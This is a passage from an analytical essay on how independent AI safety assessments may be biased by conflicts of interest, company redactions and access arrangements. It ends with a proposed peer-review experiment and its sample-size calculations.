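A company's framework can also be better or worse than its behaviour. If an assessor grades only the text, a company could improve its score by rewriting its framework without changing how it works. The Future of Life Institute reduces this problem by grading frameworks and the testing companies have done on their models in separate domains. It grades the frameworks with indicators from the nonprofit SaferAI.

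Checking whether companies kept their promises is more informative. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes a study that found companies kept them inconsistently. They did best on measures that help people trace the origin of content, such as watermarks, and worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. This may be partly because anyone can look for a watermark, while companies rarely reveal how they protect their weights. The Future of Life Institute does not try to grade weight security for that reason.

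### Referees with ties to developers

When a researcher submits an assessment like these to a journal or conference, some of the reviewers may work for a company it criticises, and others may have a grant from one. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla raised concerns about this kind of influence in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), which compared large technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's.

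A count of professors who have taken company money isn't enough to show that such funding biases peer review. One would also need to know how many referees of critical papers have such ties, and whether those referees judge the papers differently from others.

A conference that keeps reviewers away from their colleagues' papers has to know where reviewers work, so it could easily publish the share employed by each AI developer without naming anyone. Even a modest share would matter, because a paper that grades many companies creates many potential conflicts. If a tenth of reviewers worked for one of the graded companies, and each paper got three reviewers at random, 27% of such papers would have at least one reviewer from a graded company. The figure might be higher if reviewers could bid for papers.

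The NeurIPS conflict-of-interest rules mainly cover a reviewer's ties to the authors, so a Google employee could normally review a paper in which academics give Google a low score. A better rule for this kind of paper would also exclude anyone whose employer the paper grades. That would require authors to list the graded companies when they submit.

The existing rule can have odd effects when authors change jobs. Kevin Klyman, a lead author on the 2025 transparency index, joined Google in October 2025. Under a rule like NeurIPS's, Google's staff would then be his colleagues and could not review the paper, although they already had a stake in Google's score before he moved. The move also created a possible conflict of interest for the authors. Wan and colleagues disclosed it and said that they had finalised every score beforehand, that Klyman had no further part in the project, and that another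 author had independently reviewed his contributions. Google's score fell by six points in that edition, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

It is also unclear whether a reviewer's tie to a ranked company would bias them for or against an index. An index ranks competitors, so a Google employee who is annoyed by Google's C may be pleased with xAI's F. An Anthropic employee may like an index that ranks Anthropic first, or resent that it gave Anthropic only a C plus. A reviewer from a company can also know things that academics don't, such as that the company ran a test the authors think it skipped. That could be a good reason to doubt a conclusion, but it helps the editor only if the reviewer explains it.

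### Access on the company's terms

Assessors need a developer's permission to see more than its public documents. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators could instead examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

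Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove some sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after the announcement, gives some idea of how much a company can remove without a veto. The report is about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information was confidential and could help other developers advance faster.

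That reason is plausible, since competitors would like to know the details of how a company speeds up its research. But readers can't check METR's conclusions, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so they can't tell whether it chose the right one. METR could still say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Google employees whose managers had softened their papers could not normally print a note saying so.

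OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research also described its terms in a post, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), as did Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

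| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six staff, similar to employees | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks, a handful of models and selected internal evaluations |
| What the company may redact | Non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
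| Other limits on publishing | No veto over conclusions | Staff conversations need OpenAI's attestation or independent confirmation | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the assessor may reveal | Whether redactions occurred and whether findings depended on them | How redactions and refused attestations limit the conclusions | Which access OpenAI refused and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

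*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms, which address the possibility that a company might use confidentiality to protect its reputation. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". This is a good rule, but it will be hard to enforce because unfavourable information about a company's internal systems is usually confidential too.

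The rule about conversations has a similar weakness. Apollo Research can print what an employee says only if OpenAI confirms it. This is reasonable because one employee can be mistaken, but OpenAI can decline to confirm, and some facts about how a company makes decisions exist only in its employees' memories. If OpenAI declines, Apollo Research can still report the refusal and how it limits the findings.

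Transluce faces the clearest restriction, because it can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses internally but hasn't released, even though it will have access to at least one. Its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access and redactions. Transluce says the committee is independent of OpenAI's management.

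Sam Altman had promised outside researchers employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than that, and Transluce says its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had fallen short of the promise, but was glad that it had voluntarily agreed to credible assessments.

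### Dependence without payment

Money is the most obvious way for a company to influence an assessor. Transluce and its staff are taking no money from OpenAI. OpenAI pays only for computing, and also provides equipment and a workspace. Anthropic states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

An assessor can still depend on a company for access. OpenAI must approve the Transluce employees who take part and decides whether to grant any further access they request. The two organizations also intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report at about the time it needs OpenAI's agreement to the second assessment. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which would make retaliation easier to notice. But an assessor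 who needs one company's permission could soften a report without being threatened, just as a critic who depends on one funder can soften a paper.

Mowshowitz considers Goodfire's relationship with OpenAI closer to ordinary contract work. Goodfire studies the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz also relays a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If the report is accurate, the refusal is some evidence of independence, but OpenAI might make another offer.

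Friendships between assessors and AI developers' staff are harder to regulate than payments. The blog post *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR was not a meaningful check because it was too small and too close to Anthropic, and had no powers that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that accountants with comparable relationships would have to withdraw from an audit.

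The comparison sets a fair standard, but one that may be hard to meet at present. Few people can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and many of those people probably know each other. Close ties also don't prove that METR's judgments are lenient. Gyges wrote in September 2026, before the new access began, so the argument was about METR's position, not how METR had used it. In November, METR stated prominently that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence, which an assessor trying to please its host would be unlikely to do. Gyges's point about power is harder to answer, because Anthropic made the arrangement voluntarily and could presumably end it.

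Academic peer review would not solve these problems. If METR submitted its report to a journal, the referees could not examine the redacted evidence. They could reasonably reject the paper because they had no way to check its conclusions, and a referee who wanted to protect Anthropic could give the same reason. A company that controls the evidence can therefore make critical research harder to publish without influencing the referees.

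### Venues that may favour criticism

Peer review could also be biased in favor of critical findings. A low grade for a famous company is more newsworthy than a high one, so editors may expect it to attract more readers. Referees who distrust AI companies might accept a paper that finds broken promises with little scrutiny, but question the funding of one that finds the promises were kept. The acceptance of all three transparency indices is compatible with either this bias or fair review.

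Assessors can have strong views of their own. The Future of Life Institute chose experts who had no conflicts of interest, but the panel included the founder of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger, who initiated a well-known public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. In Koehler's survey, belief alone skewed ratings, and it can affect an industry's opponents as easily as its employees.

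Some of the institute's indicators also reward agreement on policy. One records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A company that considers such a ban unworkable would do worse on this indicator, however careful its engineering. The indicator is one of ten in the information-sharing domain, so it probably has little effect on the overall grade. However, the experts set the weights, and nobody else knows them.

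However, another panel member, Sharon Li, was program chair of ICML in 2026, so she helped run one of the conferences that might review such work. Someone in that role would probably not have joined the panel if the field's leaders all regarded criticism of companies as illegitimate. The transparency team also gave IBM 95 out of 100, so its method can produce high scores.

### A test with two versions of one paper

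None of the experiments described in earlier sections gave referees a paper about an AI developer, but Mahoney's design would suit the question well. Researchers would write one manuscript about whether a developer kept its safety commitments and randomly assign each half of the referees a different version. The developer would have kept most of its commitments in one version and broken most of them in the other.

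Suppose referees recommend acceptance for 35% of the favourable copies and 25% of the critical ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% level, the number of reviews needed in each group is

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.30 × 0.70) + 0.842 × √(0.35 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.75))² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 329

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, the 0.842 comes from the 80% chance of detection, and the 0.30 is the average of the two acceptance rates. The experiment would therefore need 658 independent reviews, ten times as many as Mahoney collected. Referees would have to submit their scores before discussing the paper, because several reviews swayed by one persuasive colleague would provide little more information than a single review.

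This would show whether the result affected the reviews, but not whether ties to industry were responsible, since all referees might prefer good news. The researchers would have to recruit referees with and without ties and compare how strongly each group preferred good news. If referees with ties recommended 35% of the favorable versions and 25% of the critical ones, and those without ties recommended 30% of both, the researchers would need about 655 reviews for each combination of referee group and version, or roughly 2,600 altogether. At three hours each, the reviews would take 7,800 hours, nearly nine times the estimate for Epstein's experiment on social work journals.

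The test would need far fewer reviews if the two groups of referees were biased in opposite directions. If referees without ties preferred the critical version by ten percentage points, the gap between the groups would double, and about 650 reviews in total would be enough to detect it. Having referees rate the method would also reduce the number needed, because a scale contains more information than a yes or no. To detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the two versions within one group of referees, the researchers would need about 175 reviews of each version. Such ratings are also the better measure of unfairness, as they were in Mahoney's experiment.

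The researchers could not assign ties to developers at random. People who work for developers may differ from academics in age, speciality and knowledge of company practice, and any of these could explain a difference between the groups. Matching referees by field and experience would help. It would also help to separate current employees from people who once had a company grant, because combining them might hide a strong effect among the employees.

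The hardest choice is whether to name a real developer or an invented one. A false report that a real company broke its promises could leak and do harm, while a report about an invented company threatens nobody. Researchers could use a real developer's record on two sets of commitments, one it kept and one it broke, and apply the same method to each. The findings would be true in both versions, but reviewers might respond to the difference in commitments as well as the result. Alternatively, the researchers could warn reviewers beforehand that they might receive an invented manuscript, as in the antibiotic experiment, and tell them the truth as soon as they submitted their reviews.

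Redactions happen before a referee sees anything, so an experiment on referees would not detect bias in them, but a separate audit could. Before a company reviews an assessor's draft, the assessor would list each piece of evidence and mark it as favourable or unfavourable to the company. Someone with access to both versions, such as the committee that receives Transluce's unredacted findings, could then count how many items of each kind the company removed. If it removed 30% of the favourable items and 60% of the unfavourable ones, 42 items of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Unfavourable evidence might also be legitimately more sensitive, for example if it described an unfixed security weakness, so the auditors would need to grade each item's sensitivity, preferably without knowing which ones the company had removed.
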